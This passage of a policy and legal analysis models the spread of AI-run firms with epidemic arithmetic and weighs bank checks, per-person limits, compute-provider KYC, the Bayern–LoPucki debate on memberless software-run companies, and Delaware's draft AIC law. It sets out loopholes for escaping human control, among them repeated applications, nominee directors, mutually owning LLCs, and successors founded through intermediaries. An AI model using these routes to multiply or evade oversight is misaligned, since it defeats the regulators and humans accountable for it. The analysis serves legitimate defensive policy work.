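q = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each bank admits only one such applicant in ten, so p = 0.1. A firm that can try twenty banks has a chance of about 0.88 of getting an account, and R is about 1.3, so the population grows. With the same p, a firm that can try only three banks has a chance of about 0.27, and R falls to about 0.4, so the population shrinks.

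| Banks tried | q if p = 0.1 | R if p = 0.1 | q if p = 0.05 | R if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 1.48 | 0.87 | 1.31 |

The right-hand columns show R if every bank becomes twice as strict. For a firm that tries twenty banks, R drops from 1.32 to 0.96, just below 1. But R is back at 1.3 for a firm that tries forty, and software that has filled in twenty applications can easily fill in twenty more. Limiting the number of tries works much better. If each firm could try only three banks, each bank could admit 30 per cent of successor firms, three times as many as in the first example, and R would still be slightly below 1.

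Banks could share their refusals to limit how many times a firm can try to open an account. If one bank's refusal bound all the others, a firm would in effect have a single try, and R would be 0.15. Hadfield's off-switch would go further, since it would also apply to firms that already had accounts.

A shared list of refused applicants would have to identify them by something harder to replace than a company name, such as the human registrant or a key that the registry had issued to the agent. A list of names would be nearly useless, because a new Ohio company costs $99. One bank can tighten its own rules without cooperating with others, which may be why that reform is easier to adopt.

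Banks may not decide independently, which could make repeated applications either less or more likely to succeed than assumed. Banks that buy their identity checks from the same supplier may all refuse the same applicants, so twenty applications might give a firm no better chance than three or four independent ones. But if firms learned from each refusal, p, the chance of approval, would rise with every attempt.

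A more serious problem is that the firm itself chooses a. If it attempts fifty successors instead of five, the gatekeepers have to keep q below 7 per cent, which is much harder. The best reply is that each new company costs at least $179 in first-year fees, at the prices quoted earlier, and needs some money to start with. A parent with $10,000 to spare can give five successors $2,000 each or fifty successors $200 each, before fees. The poorer ones would presumably fail more often, so s would tend to fall as a increased. This reply is weaker for a firm that sells software and needs hardly any capital.

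Gatekeepers can also reduce s by closing accounts after they have opened them. If the monitoring already required of banks stopped a third of the successor firms that would otherwise have survived to found others, s would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and R would be about 0.9 even with twenty banks to try. A bank that discovers its mistake late can therefore still help if the firm has not yet founded its successors.

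Luck also matters when there are only a few firms, so if the first few AI-run firms left no lasting descendants, that would be poor evidence that the checks were working. According to *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, an infection with an R above 1 can still die out by chance, with probability 1/R^n if it starts from n cases. If AI-run firms behaved in the same way and R were 1.3, a line of descent from a single firm would die out about three times in four, but ten such lines would all die out only about 7 per cent of the time. The exact figures depend on how unevenly success is spread among firms.

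### Firms that people found, and a limit per person

An R below 1 doesn't guarantee that AI-run firms will be few, because people can go on founding them. Mummah, Hoff and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, studied the same situation in diseases such as monkeypox, which people catch from animals and then pass on rather poorly. Each person infected by an animal infects R others on average, each of those infects R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total per introduction is:

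1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

An AI-run firm with a human founder corresponds to a person infected by an animal. Each such firm eventually leads to about 1.7 firms, counting itself, if R is 0.4, and to ten if R is 0.9. If people founded 10,000 AI-run firms, the totals would reach about 17,000 and 100,000, even though registries and banks had kept R below 1 in both cases.

Mummah and colleagues also worked out when health authorities should prevent introductions and when they should prevent spread between people. Halving the introductions always halves the total, but the effect of halving R depends on its initial value. If R starts at 0.9, halving it cuts the total per introduction from 10 to 1.8, but if R starts at 0.4, the total falls only from about 1.7 to 1.25. Halving introductions and halving R are equally effective when R starts at two-thirds.

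If bank checks already held R at 0.4, reducing the number of AI-run firms that people start would lower the total more than tightening the checks would. But companies such as Meow encourage customers to start such firms, and a government might not want to discourage this. It may instead be concerned about firms that multiply without anyone deciding that they should, in which case R matters more than the total.

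A limit on the number of firms per person would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. If the law let each verified human be the registrant for at most c AI-run firms at a time, and H people were willing to do so, there could never be more than c × H such firms, no matter how many successors each firm attempted or how many banks it tried. With a limit of three and 20,000 willing people, the maximum would be 60,000. Once that maximum was reached, a new firm could open only when an old one closed.

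If the limit covered all companies, gatekeepers would not need to know which ones AI systems ran. This is a considerable advantage because present checks reveal so little about agents. But the limit would also restrict people who own many companies for ordinary reasons, so the law would need exceptions, and AI-run firms might then try to qualify for them.

The IRS's daily limit on employer identification numbers is different, because it slows a registrant down but lets the total rise for ever.

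*Personhood credentials* (2024) offers a closer model, a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives each person only one credential, but someone with credentials from four issuers might be able to register as four people unless the registry accepted only one issuer's credentials. *Personhood credentials* also warns that an issuer may struggle to enforce its limit if people can too easily cancel a credential and get another. A limit on firms would have the same weakness if registrants could stop being counted while their firms kept operating.

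Someone would also have to count each owner's firms. Ohio's registry couldn't do this because it doesn't have owners' names, but the IRS could use its records of responsible parties. A state acting alone would gain little, since founders could register elsewhere and some states profit from attracting them.

The number of people willing to lend their names is also uncertain, and depends on what AI-run firms would pay and how much risk registrants would take. If registrants were personally liable for what their firms did, fewer would agree and those who did would charge more. A limit of three firms per person would do little to restrict the total if a firm could recruit strangers online for $50 each.

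### Checks on sellers of computing power

Each additional compulsory check can lower R because a new firm must pass all of them, whereas it can apply to several banks and needs only one to accept it. If a firm has to pass both a bank and a seller of computing power, and the two decide independently, its chance of admission is the product of the two chances. In the example with twenty banks, where R was about 1.3, a check on computing power that stopped only one successor firm in four would bring R just below 1.

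*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make sure sellers of computing power identify their customers. The scheme was aimed at developers of the most advanced AI models. It would have set a threshold of computing power, adjusted over time, to catch high-risk development while affecting other customers as little as possible. Providers would have kept records and reported high-risk customers to the government. An AI-run translation agency would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

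In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains. The companies would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on executive orders that Donald Trump issued in January 2021 and Joe Biden issued in October 2023. The Trump administration repealed Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a collection of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

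Customer checks for computing power entered American law in 2026 through export controls. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

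A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre won't hand over information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a stronger incentive to ask about those customers than most company registries have to ask about the firms they register.

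The Bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. It also notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to grant it such powers, apparently because the Bureau thought it lacked them. The rule may therefore face a legal challenge.

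The 2026 rules target China and other listed countries, and neither makes a cloud company identify a small domestic customer. They still set a useful precedent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may have to find out about their customers' customers. Checks on AI-run firms would have to extend that far too, because such a firm usually buys access to a finished model from a provider, and that provider is the cloud company's customer.

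### The cost to honest firms

Any check strict enough to be effective will also burden people who have done nothing wrong. CDT, a civil-liberties group, raised this problem with the 2024 proposal in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*. The rule was about foreigners, but a cloud company can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so American customers would have had to prove their status too. CDT also objected to storing foreign customers' data for a long time, and argued that some required disclosures would violate an existing privacy law.

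Being refused by a bank harms a firm more than paperwork does. Honest businesses can also show the patterns that banks find suspicious. A small exporter may have owners in several countries, and an online shop may send payments in rapid sequence because it uses ordinary accounting software. Hadfield and colleagues concede that extending KYC across the economy would be burdensome and hard to do evenly, and that tight restrictions might push agents towards cryptocurrencies. They do not estimate how many honest firms would lose access to banks, so it is hard to judge whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

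Sharing refusals among banks is the most effective measure against successor firms, but also the most dangerous for honest ones. Suppose that each bank accepts nine in ten honest applicants. If banks decide independently, an honest founder who tries three of them has a one in a thousand chance of being refused by all three. If the first refusal binds every bank, the chance of being left without an account rises to one in ten. Americans file about five million business applications a year. If each led to an application for a bank account, about 5,000 honest founders would be shut out in the first case and about 500,000 in the second.

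Supporters of the checks reply, fairly persuasively, that R only has to be below 1. A shared list could bar an applicant after three refusals instead of one. On the figures used here, R would then be about 0.4, and the banks would wrongly shut out one honest founder in a thousand. Barring applicants after one refusal would reduce R to 0.15 but shut out a hundred times as many honest founders. A government that wanted to limit AI-run firms and also protect honest founders would set the threshold at three refusals, or possibly a little higher.

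The checks could also vary with the risk. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their scheme that would apply only in areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, and they would place no new identification duties on humans who act for themselves. Most founders would never notice a limit of three or four AI-run firms per person. It would mainly affect people who run many small companies, and they could apply for an exemption.

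The figure of one in a thousand is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that banks refuse honest founders independently of one another. Banks worry about similar things, so a founder who seems odd to one will often seem odd to the next two. For those founders, applying to three banks may help little more than applying to one. They would need a way to appeal to a person who could look at the business itself and take them off the list.

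## The case that company law cannot keep AI systems out of control

A limit on how many companies each person may register works only if every company has a person behind it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law doesn't require one. He thinks an LLC can lawfully keep operating after losing its last owner, with software making its decisions. Lynn LoPucki of the University of California, Los Angeles, agrees that software can take control of companies, but he considers this a grave danger and doubts that governments can prevent it.

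### How an LLC might carry on without an owner

Bayern's argument in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* begins with the operating agreement, the private contract that sets out how an LLC makes its decisions. State laws let the founders decide most of what it contains. Bayern points out that some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and nobody fully understands. Courts will enforce these payments if the agreement provides for them. An agreement could also commit a company to buy or sell whenever a program produces a certain output.

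His earlier article *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that parties can write any rule a program follows into an enforceable agreement. A court must be able to establish what the program's output was, but the program need not be intelligent, so even a thermostat could in principle control a company.

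Under this arrangement, the legal person is the company, not the software. The company owns the property, signs the contracts and goes to court, while the software determines what the company does. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) claims only these basic capacities and leaves aside constitutional rights such as free speech.

Normally an LLC's members, who are its owners, can rewrite its operating agreement and overrule the software. Bayern claims that all the members can leave, which would produce a memberless company governed only by its operating agreement. Whether such a company could last depends on the rules about dissolution, when a company stops its ordinary business and starts to settle its affairs.

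More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under this act, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. The act lists the dissolution rules that founders cannot change, and this one isn't on the list. New York's law allows a company 180 days without members, or another period set by its operating agreement. Virginia's law lets a company start with no members and sets no default time limit after the last one leaves.

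The uniform act's drafters deliberately allowed for companies that don't yet have an owner, because some lawyers form companies in advance and keep them "on the shelf" until a client needs one. Bayern relies on rules meant for this temporary gap to support companies that stay ownerless permanently, though he concedes that people use ownerless companies for much more limited purposes.

He also argues that dissolution wouldn't end the company at once. A dissolved company can still sue, collect debts and sell its assets while somebody winds up its affairs. Winding up can take years, and he thinks software could direct it. That might keep one company going for a while, but it would be a poor way to multiply, because a company that is supposed to be settling its debts would struggle to justify spending its money on founding another.

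Bayern (2021) later argued more broadly that "a contract", or something very like one, can in effect act as a legal entity. A memberless company would still have to obey regulators and answer lawsuits, and it would lose those lawsuits by default if its software couldn't arrange for a lawyer.

### Whether courts would accept it

Matthew Scherer, who has written several critiques of Bayern's theory, thinks American courts would refuse to recognise a company without members. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies largely on how the statutes define an LLC. New York defines it as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company with no members is no longer an LLC.

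Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly lets a company exist without members for a 180-day period. This is a good answer because, if the definition worked as Scherer says, a company would cease to be an LLC the day its last member left, and the 180-day period would have no purpose.

Scherer also infers that a company must have either members or managers, because the uniform act distinguishes member-managed companies from manager-managed ones. But the act defines a member-managed company as one that isn't manager-managed, so a company with neither would technically count as member-managed. Scherer points out that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a further sign that legislators expected humans to be in charge. Bayern answers that companies have managed other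 companies for decades, in New York and elsewhere, despite such pronouns.

Scherer's broader objection is harder to dismiss. He thinks that even if the wording of the statutes permits such a company, a court would find the result absurd and look for a way to avoid it. Bayern asks what the court would then do. He imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover the arrangement and sue. It isn't clear what legal wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if they win.

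The example is effective partly because the neighbours have a weak case. An unpaid supplier or a state attorney general would have a stronger case, and a judge could order the company to wind up without reversing its past sales. Bayern accepts that the state could seek to dissolve a memberless company. He cites no court decision about a memberless company run by software, so he and Scherer are both predicting what judges would do.

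Two recent decisions raise a problem that neither man discusses in this exchange. According to SGR Law's *NY LLCs Not Automatically Bound to Operating Agreement* (2025), a New York appeals court held that an LLC is bound by its operating agreement only if the company itself has signed it. Otherwise, the agreement binds only the members who signed. If they have all left a memberless company, it is hard to see whom the agreement still governs. A company that had signed would presumably avoid the problem, but the rulings show that courts don't always treat the agreement as the company's constitution.

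Somebody might also claim the company's money. Fagan notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that property law can give abandoned property to a new owner if nobody can trace the old one, and that self-replicating, economically independent AI systems complicate such rules. A memberless company partly avoids this problem because it owns the software and the bank balance, even though nobody owns the company.

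### Owners who cannot intervene

Bayern's argument would still hold if the law required every LLC to have a member, because two LLCs could own each other. LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies, but accepts that this circular arrangement would satisfy them.

An operating agreement can also leave human owners in place but make it almost impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines a company with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and scattered around the world, in which 990 must agree before anything changes. The example is extreme, but rules requiring more than a simple majority are common in small businesses. Courts can dissolve a company whose owners are deadlocked, but they rarely do. A member normally has to request it, and members who were paid a small sum to join may not care enough to do so.

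This makes it difficult to define human control in law. A legislature could easily require at least one member, but it would also have to decide how much power that member needs, and many ordinary investors have very little.

### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Company law elsewhere is less open to companies run by software. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined the law of three European countries and found that each had some obstacle to a company without humans.

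Every company in the United Kingdom must have at least one human director. In 2015 Parliament passed a ban on companies serving as directors at all, but it had not taken effect when Bayern and colleagues wrote. But a limited liability partnership (LLP) needs no board, and its two required members can both be companies. Those members could agree to treat a program's decisions as the partnership's own.

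British law doesn't expressly close an LLP if both members then leave, but Bayern and colleagues doubt the LLP would survive for long. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up. A memberless LLP also couldn't file valid accounts, which members have to authenticate, so the registrar might eventually strike it off. They conclude that an LLP run by software would do better to keep its two members.

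German lawyers have debated the ownerless company since 1915, when Max Hachenburg argued that one could exist indefinitely. A few scholars consider it illegal from the start, while most accept it only as a temporary state before dissolution. One of their main objections is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that capable software would remove this objection. However, German law also requires a human director. Critics have challenged that rule as unconstitutional, but in 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld a similar one.

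Bayern and colleagues say that the owner of a German limited company must also be human. LoPucki reads German law as allowing one company to own another, which fits ordinary practice better, since many German companies are subsidiaries.

Swiss companies can't own all of their own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, and humans must sit on their governing bodies. A director could let software run the business but might be liable for its decisions as if they were the director's own. A Swiss foundation never has members, but it needs at least three human trustees and a purpose that benefits someone, and a government authority supervises it permanently. In all three countries the ordinary company structure still includes a human somewhere, but that human doesn't necessarily decide anything.

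### LoPucki's four claims

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity that software controls without any human participation. A company doesn't qualify if a human can still modify the software. Judging by the published accounts, none of the agent-led formations of 2026 would meet this definition. Of his four claims about such entities, two are mainly about what the law allows, one is about what governments know, and one is a prediction about what governments will do.

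**LoPucki argues that software can lawfully control most kinds of company, not only LLCs.** Bayern had thought an ordinary American corporation could not run without humans because its directors must be natural persons. LoPucki noticed that Delaware requires a board unless the corporation's founding certificate provides otherwise. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate said that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware's secretary of state accepted the filing.

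The experiment shows that the registry would register such a corporation. It is weaker evidence that a court would uphold the arrangement, although several corporate-law scholars read the statute as LoPucki does.

LoPucki also examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including China, India, Japan and the Cayman Islands. All required an owner from the start but allowed that owner to be another company. Five required the controlling company to name a human to act for it. He thinks these rules, except in Switzerland and China, are meant to provide someone to hold accountable, not someone with independent judgment.

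Since then, some American legislatures have moved in the direction he feared. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Bayern cites Vermont, where an LLC may use a blockchain, a shared digital record, for all or part of its governance. But these laws don't show that legislators wanted companies with no humans, and even the AI-managed company that Delaware has considered would keep one member.

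**Companies can move to escape regulation.** This is also largely a claim about law, and it is well founded. American states follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the place where a company is registered governs its internal organisation. A company can register in one state and do all its business in another. If the state where it is registered changes the rules, it can form a new company elsewhere, transfer its assets to that company and dissolve, without moving its computers.

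For Europe, LoPucki relies on a case about a company that was formed in Britain but did all its business in Denmark. The European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the company's branch, even though the founders had used a British company to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. Britain has since left the European Union, so a new British company can't rely on the same right, but its founders could still register a company in a member state.

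A company that moves in this way only replaces itself, but LoPucki also worries about companies that spread copies of themselves across borders so that no single government can destroy them all. In his example, ten jurisdictions are considering a ban, and each has a 90 per cent chance of adopting it. If a firm had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. The chance that at least one survived would be 65 per cent if the ten decisions were independent, but governments often imitate each other's laws, which would make the chance smaller.

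**Governments cannot tell who controls the companies they register.** LoPucki made this claim about 2018, when most American states did not ask for owners' names. A bill to make companies identify the people who control them had been before Congress for nine years, and he thought it had little chance of passing.

Congress later passed such a law, so the prediction was wrong. But the 2025 exemption for companies formed in the United States leaves state registries much as he described them. The IRS still asks for a responsible human, so his claim fits registries better than it fits government as a whole. Even an accurate list of owners would not show whether an owner or a program was making the decisions.

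**Charter competition makes regulation virtually impossible.** In charter competition, states and countries try to attract company registrations by offering favourable law. Registration can be very profitable for a small state, and fees and taxes on companies supplied 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. LoPucki predicts that governments will therefore keep offering companies less regulation, and that a government that resists will lose them to others.

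The evidence since 2018 is mixed. The new laws for code-run businesses are what LoPucki would expect if states were competing for a new kind of customer. But Congress passed an ownership law despite the opposition he described, and the later retreat from that law doesn't clearly support him either. As he notes, company fees are an insignificant share of a national government's budget, so Congress and the Treasury have much less reason than Delaware to compete for registrations. Competition may explain why Delaware doesn't act alone, but it doesn't explain why the federal government would be unable to act.

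Charter competition discourages individual states from regulating, but national governments can override it if they are willing to, so "virtually impossible" is too strong.

LoPucki also expects algorithmic entities to flourish first in crime, because the threat of prison does not deter software. The agent-led companies that became known in 2026 were commercial products whose makers wanted publicity. They are poor evidence against him, because a criminal enterprise would avoid publicity.

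### Human directors and the power of courts

Britain and Germany already require companies to have a human director. LoPucki argues that such a rule would not stop AI systems from controlling companies, because nominee directors are easy to hire and some contracts require them to resign within a week if asked. The law obliges directors to act in the company's interests, but nominees widely ignore this duty. According to LoPucki, a newspaper investigation found two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies.

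If one person could direct 4,000 companies, 25 people could serve 100,000 firms, so requiring every company to have a human director would hardly slow the growth in the number of AI-run firms. If the law let each person serve only three firms, those 100,000 firms would need more than 33,000 directors. The number of companies one director may serve affects how far AI-run firms can multiply much more than whether the director has real influence.

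LoPucki sees a stronger barrier to AI control of companies that sell shares to the public. American securities law requires anyone who controls more than 5 per cent of such a company's shares to disclose that control. Software could control a public company through other companies, but he thinks it would have to commit securities fraud to keep its nature secret. The disclosure rule does little to limit small private firms, which are much easier to found.

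Courts can also act after a company is formed. Under the uniform act, an operating agreement can't remove the power of a court or state official to dissolve the company. In some circumstances, courts can treat a company and whoever controls it as one. If the same person controlled twenty supposedly separate firms, that treatment could expose all of them to the debts of one.

These powers are strongest where the company is registered. LoPucki cites cases holding that one American state can't dissolve another's companies, and notes that courts often apply the law of a company's home state when deciding whether to disregard its separate legal status. A court elsewhere can still seize any assets within its jurisdiction.

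Dissolution could reduce the reproduction number only if somebody noticed the firm, brought a case and won it before the firm founded its successors. Operating agreements are usually private, so a creditor may not know that the company it is suing has no members. Courts are therefore better suited to stopping a particular harmful firm than to limiting a population of firms that look harmless.

### What a single cooperating human changes

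Bayern thinks much of this argument is beside the point because software can already do nearly everything a company can if one human cooperates. Everyone accepts that an LLC may have a single owner. That owner can tell the company to follow a program, then choose never to interfere. Bayern doubts that the owner's formal right to change the agreement makes much difference, especially if another contract forbids the owner from using that right.

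In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern takes the owner's right to rewrite the company's agreement more seriously. He calls a company with a single owner "fragile" because it depends on the continued cooperation of that person, who could change the agreement at any time and take all the money. He therefore thinks software has more freedom if many owners must agree to a change, or if there are no owners.

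LoPucki gives three further reasons why the human matters. A human owner may refuse to do something cruel, and the police can threaten that person with prison. The third reason is that needing a human makes a firm harder to copy. If an AI-run firm needs no human, copying it may take little more than a new registration and a copy of its software. Otherwise, each copy requires either a new trustworthy recruit, who takes time to find, or the same person, which gives courts a reason to treat all the firms as one.

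He probably makes replication sound easier than it is. He says a company can be formed in some places in an hour and for as little as $70, but the one-hour service he cites, in Delaware, cost $1,000. He also assumes that a copy of the software can trade without the money and bank account that a new firm usually needs.

Bayern's reply is persuasive about a single firm, because one willing person can give software most of the practical powers of a company. It is less persuasive about a growing number of firms, since a thousand of them would need a thousand willing people or a few who each served hundreds. The need for a cooperating human could therefore limit how many AI-run firms there are, even if it did not restrain any individual firm.

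### Whether one permissive jurisdiction is enough

Bayern and LoPucki agree that a single permissive state could be enough for such companies to exist. If Virginia's courts accepted memberless companies, for example, the other 49 states wouldn't have to change their laws. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Ohio's courts would normally accept that a Virginia company existed and could sign contracts, whatever they thought of its ownership.

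But recognition doesn't oblige anyone to do business with the company. An Ohio bank can turn it away even if an Ohio court has to accept that it exists. LoPucki notes that a state may also exclude companies from elsewhere as long as it doesn't interfere with interstate commerce, though in practice most states just ask them to register, name a local agent and pay a fee.

A permissive registry may have little effect on how much AI-run firms multiply. The earlier calculations of the reproduction number already assumed that registries refused nobody and only banks screened firms, so allowing memberless companies to register would not raise the results.

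The reproduction number might even fall if successor firms used the memberless form. Banks and the IRS both ask for a human behind the company. A memberless company that applied honestly would have no owner to name, and might have nobody else who qualified. LoPucki says that human agents or employees could open its accounts, but an employee who only carries out a program's instructions is not the person the bank is asking for.

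Bayern observes that a promoter who wanted a company with no real members could falsely list one, and that this would be hard to detect. But the company would then look to the bank like any other firm with a nominee owner, and would gain little from a law that lets it have no members. Banks that are good at spotting nominees could stop both kinds of firm. If banks miss them, AI-run firms would get in even if every state banned memberless companies.

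A permissive jurisdiction would be much more useful to AI-run firms if it also had a bank willing to serve them. Firms registered there could hold money and pay one another without satisfying a bank anywhere else. To take payments from customers abroad, they would still need foreign banks or payment providers, and those institutions could refuse to deal with the willing bank altogether. That would also cut off the bank's honest customers.

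Customers are less likely to refuse to deal with an AI-run firm. LoPucki explains that in large transactions, such as mergers, the other side usually wants a lawyer's letter confirming that the company has properly authorised the deal. He thinks a company run by software could supply the papers, but the lawyer would at least have a reason to read them. A customer who pays $20 for a translation has no such reason and will probably never ask who owns the translation firm.

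## The case for registering AI-run firms openly, and the case for refusing them

Most customers never find out who runs a small firm, and registries like Ohio's don't require firms to say. Some officials and scholars want AI-run firms to register openly as AI-run. The firms would have to set aside money for claims, keep a record of their actions and tell trading partners that software is in charge. Critics think a special legal form would protect the people who profit from such firms and leave nobody to blame. The two sides argue mostly about who pays when something goes wrong, but their proposals also affect how well authorities can limit the number of AI-run firms, which is hard to do without a way to count them.

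### The argument for recognition

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which encodes laws and regulations into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They say today's technology already makes autonomous commerce possible, and the only open question is where it will be based. If no American state lets it operate legally, they argue, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. A recognised company gives an injured party somebody to sue and some assets to collect from.

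A good argument for registration is that it gives a cheated supplier a defendant with an address and a bank balance. A supplier cheated by an anonymous program may have no remedy.

The argument is weaker as a prediction about who would register. Operators who want to stay hidden have no reason to apply, and honest ones can already put an AI system in charge of an ordinary LLC. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review of the debate by the law firm Fasken, reports that critics therefore call the choice between a special company form and no regulation a false one, and would leave AI inside companies that people run.

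Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also point out that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation met opposition before businesses adopted them widely. This is weak evidence because it leaves out legal forms that never caught on.

Supporters of open registration can still make a more modest case despite these objections. Legislators know little about how AI-run businesses behave, and they would learn something from a supervised trial with a few volunteers, even if the worst operators stayed away.

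### What Delaware's draft would create

Delaware set up an AI Commission in 2024, and a year later a subcommittee began planning a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which approved businesses operate under supervision and may be exempt from some ordinary rules. The resulting text, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and is still a draft. In late October the commission had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. At the end of November Fasken described it as awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027.

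The draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, managed by an AI agent. It defines an agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals without routine human supervision. The company has exactly one owner, called the member, who owes it duties of loyalty and care. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business personally and designate a new agent within 30 days.

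The member may in principle be a human, but only an "entity" organised under Delaware law can apply to join the trial, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Someone who wanted to test an AI-run translation business would first have to form an ordinary company to own it. Every AIC in the trial would therefore have another company between it and any human owner.

The member must put in enough cash, or securities that convert easily into cash, to make the company "adequately capitalized". That means the company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, which the draft leaves the Secretary of State to set, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC with debts of $30,000 would need assets of more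 than $80,000, including at least $50,000 in cash or near-cash.

The AI manager must keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the owner must keep the company's records for at least two years after leaving the trial. State Representative Krista Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs, and Fasken describes limits encoded in the agent that it would have to check before acting. The June text includes neither the attorney review nor the encoded limits, which may belong to a later version or to the framework that Norm Ai is helping to develop.

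A committee with ten voting members would consider each application for admission, and six would have to approve it. The members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court. Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public, prove that they have the capital and swear that they can shut the agent down. Those refused would have no right of appeal. An approved AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but could deal only with other organisations. Before each relationship began, it would have to disclose who owns it, when the test will end and how to complain.

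Applicants may also ask for exemptions from Delaware's laws, regulations and licensing requirements. Allan Kyle, a member of the state's AI subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that he couldn't foresee which regulations applicants would name. The agency that administers a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply.

The Secretary of State or her designee could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken or was about to break the law, or had strayed outside the approved purpose. The participant could appeal to the committee but not to a court. A creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC for cause, such as having too little capital.

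An AIC also dissolves as soon as it has no member. The operating agreement cannot change this rule, so the draft blocks the method Bayern found in other American LLC laws for creating a memberless company.

The trial would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Participants must wind down their tests, but the draft doesn't expressly require a company to dissolve when its test ends, and it gives AICs "perpetual duration", subject to other Delaware law. Legislators should probably settle what happens to an AIC that still has customers and money when the act expires.

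### Whether one AIC could found another

The draft contains one sentence aimed directly at chains of AI-run firms: "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC." This prevents an AIC from owning another in its own name, but not through an intermediary.

Suppose a translation AIC forms an ordinary Delaware LLC and owns all of it. The LLC then applies to join the trial and becomes the member of a new AIC that translates patents. A Delaware LLC can be a member, and the draft places no condition on who owns that LLC. Applicants aren't expressly required to name their owners, although the committee may ask for any further information it wants. The translation AIC would have to show that forming the LLC fell within its stated purpose, but it could have written a broad purpose from the start.

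The same sentence has no effect on AI-run firms that aren't AICs. An ordinary LLC in which software makes all the decisions could own an AIC directly, because the ban depends on a company's legal form, not on who runs it.

An AIC could also found a firm without owning it. The translation AIC could write the patent firm's business plan, prepare its application and train its staff of agents, while a company owned by a cooperating human submitted the papers and became the member. If the AIC did most of the work, the patent firm would be its successor, but the committee would find no ownership link between them.

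An amendment could close the first gap by barring any member that an AIC owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, and requiring applicants to name every owner in the chain up to a human. It would be harder to stop a willing human from registering a business for an AIC, because the committee would have to ask who devised the business, which company registries have never needed to know.

The draft sets no maximum number of AICs, in total or per owner, but its application process limits the number. An applicant must file separately for each innovation it wants to test, pay a fee that reflects the cost of administering the trial, and win six committee votes. A firm refused by one bank can try another, but an applicant refused by this committee cannot apply elsewhere within the trial. A committee that includes the state's chief justice also seems unlikely to approve thousands of companies.

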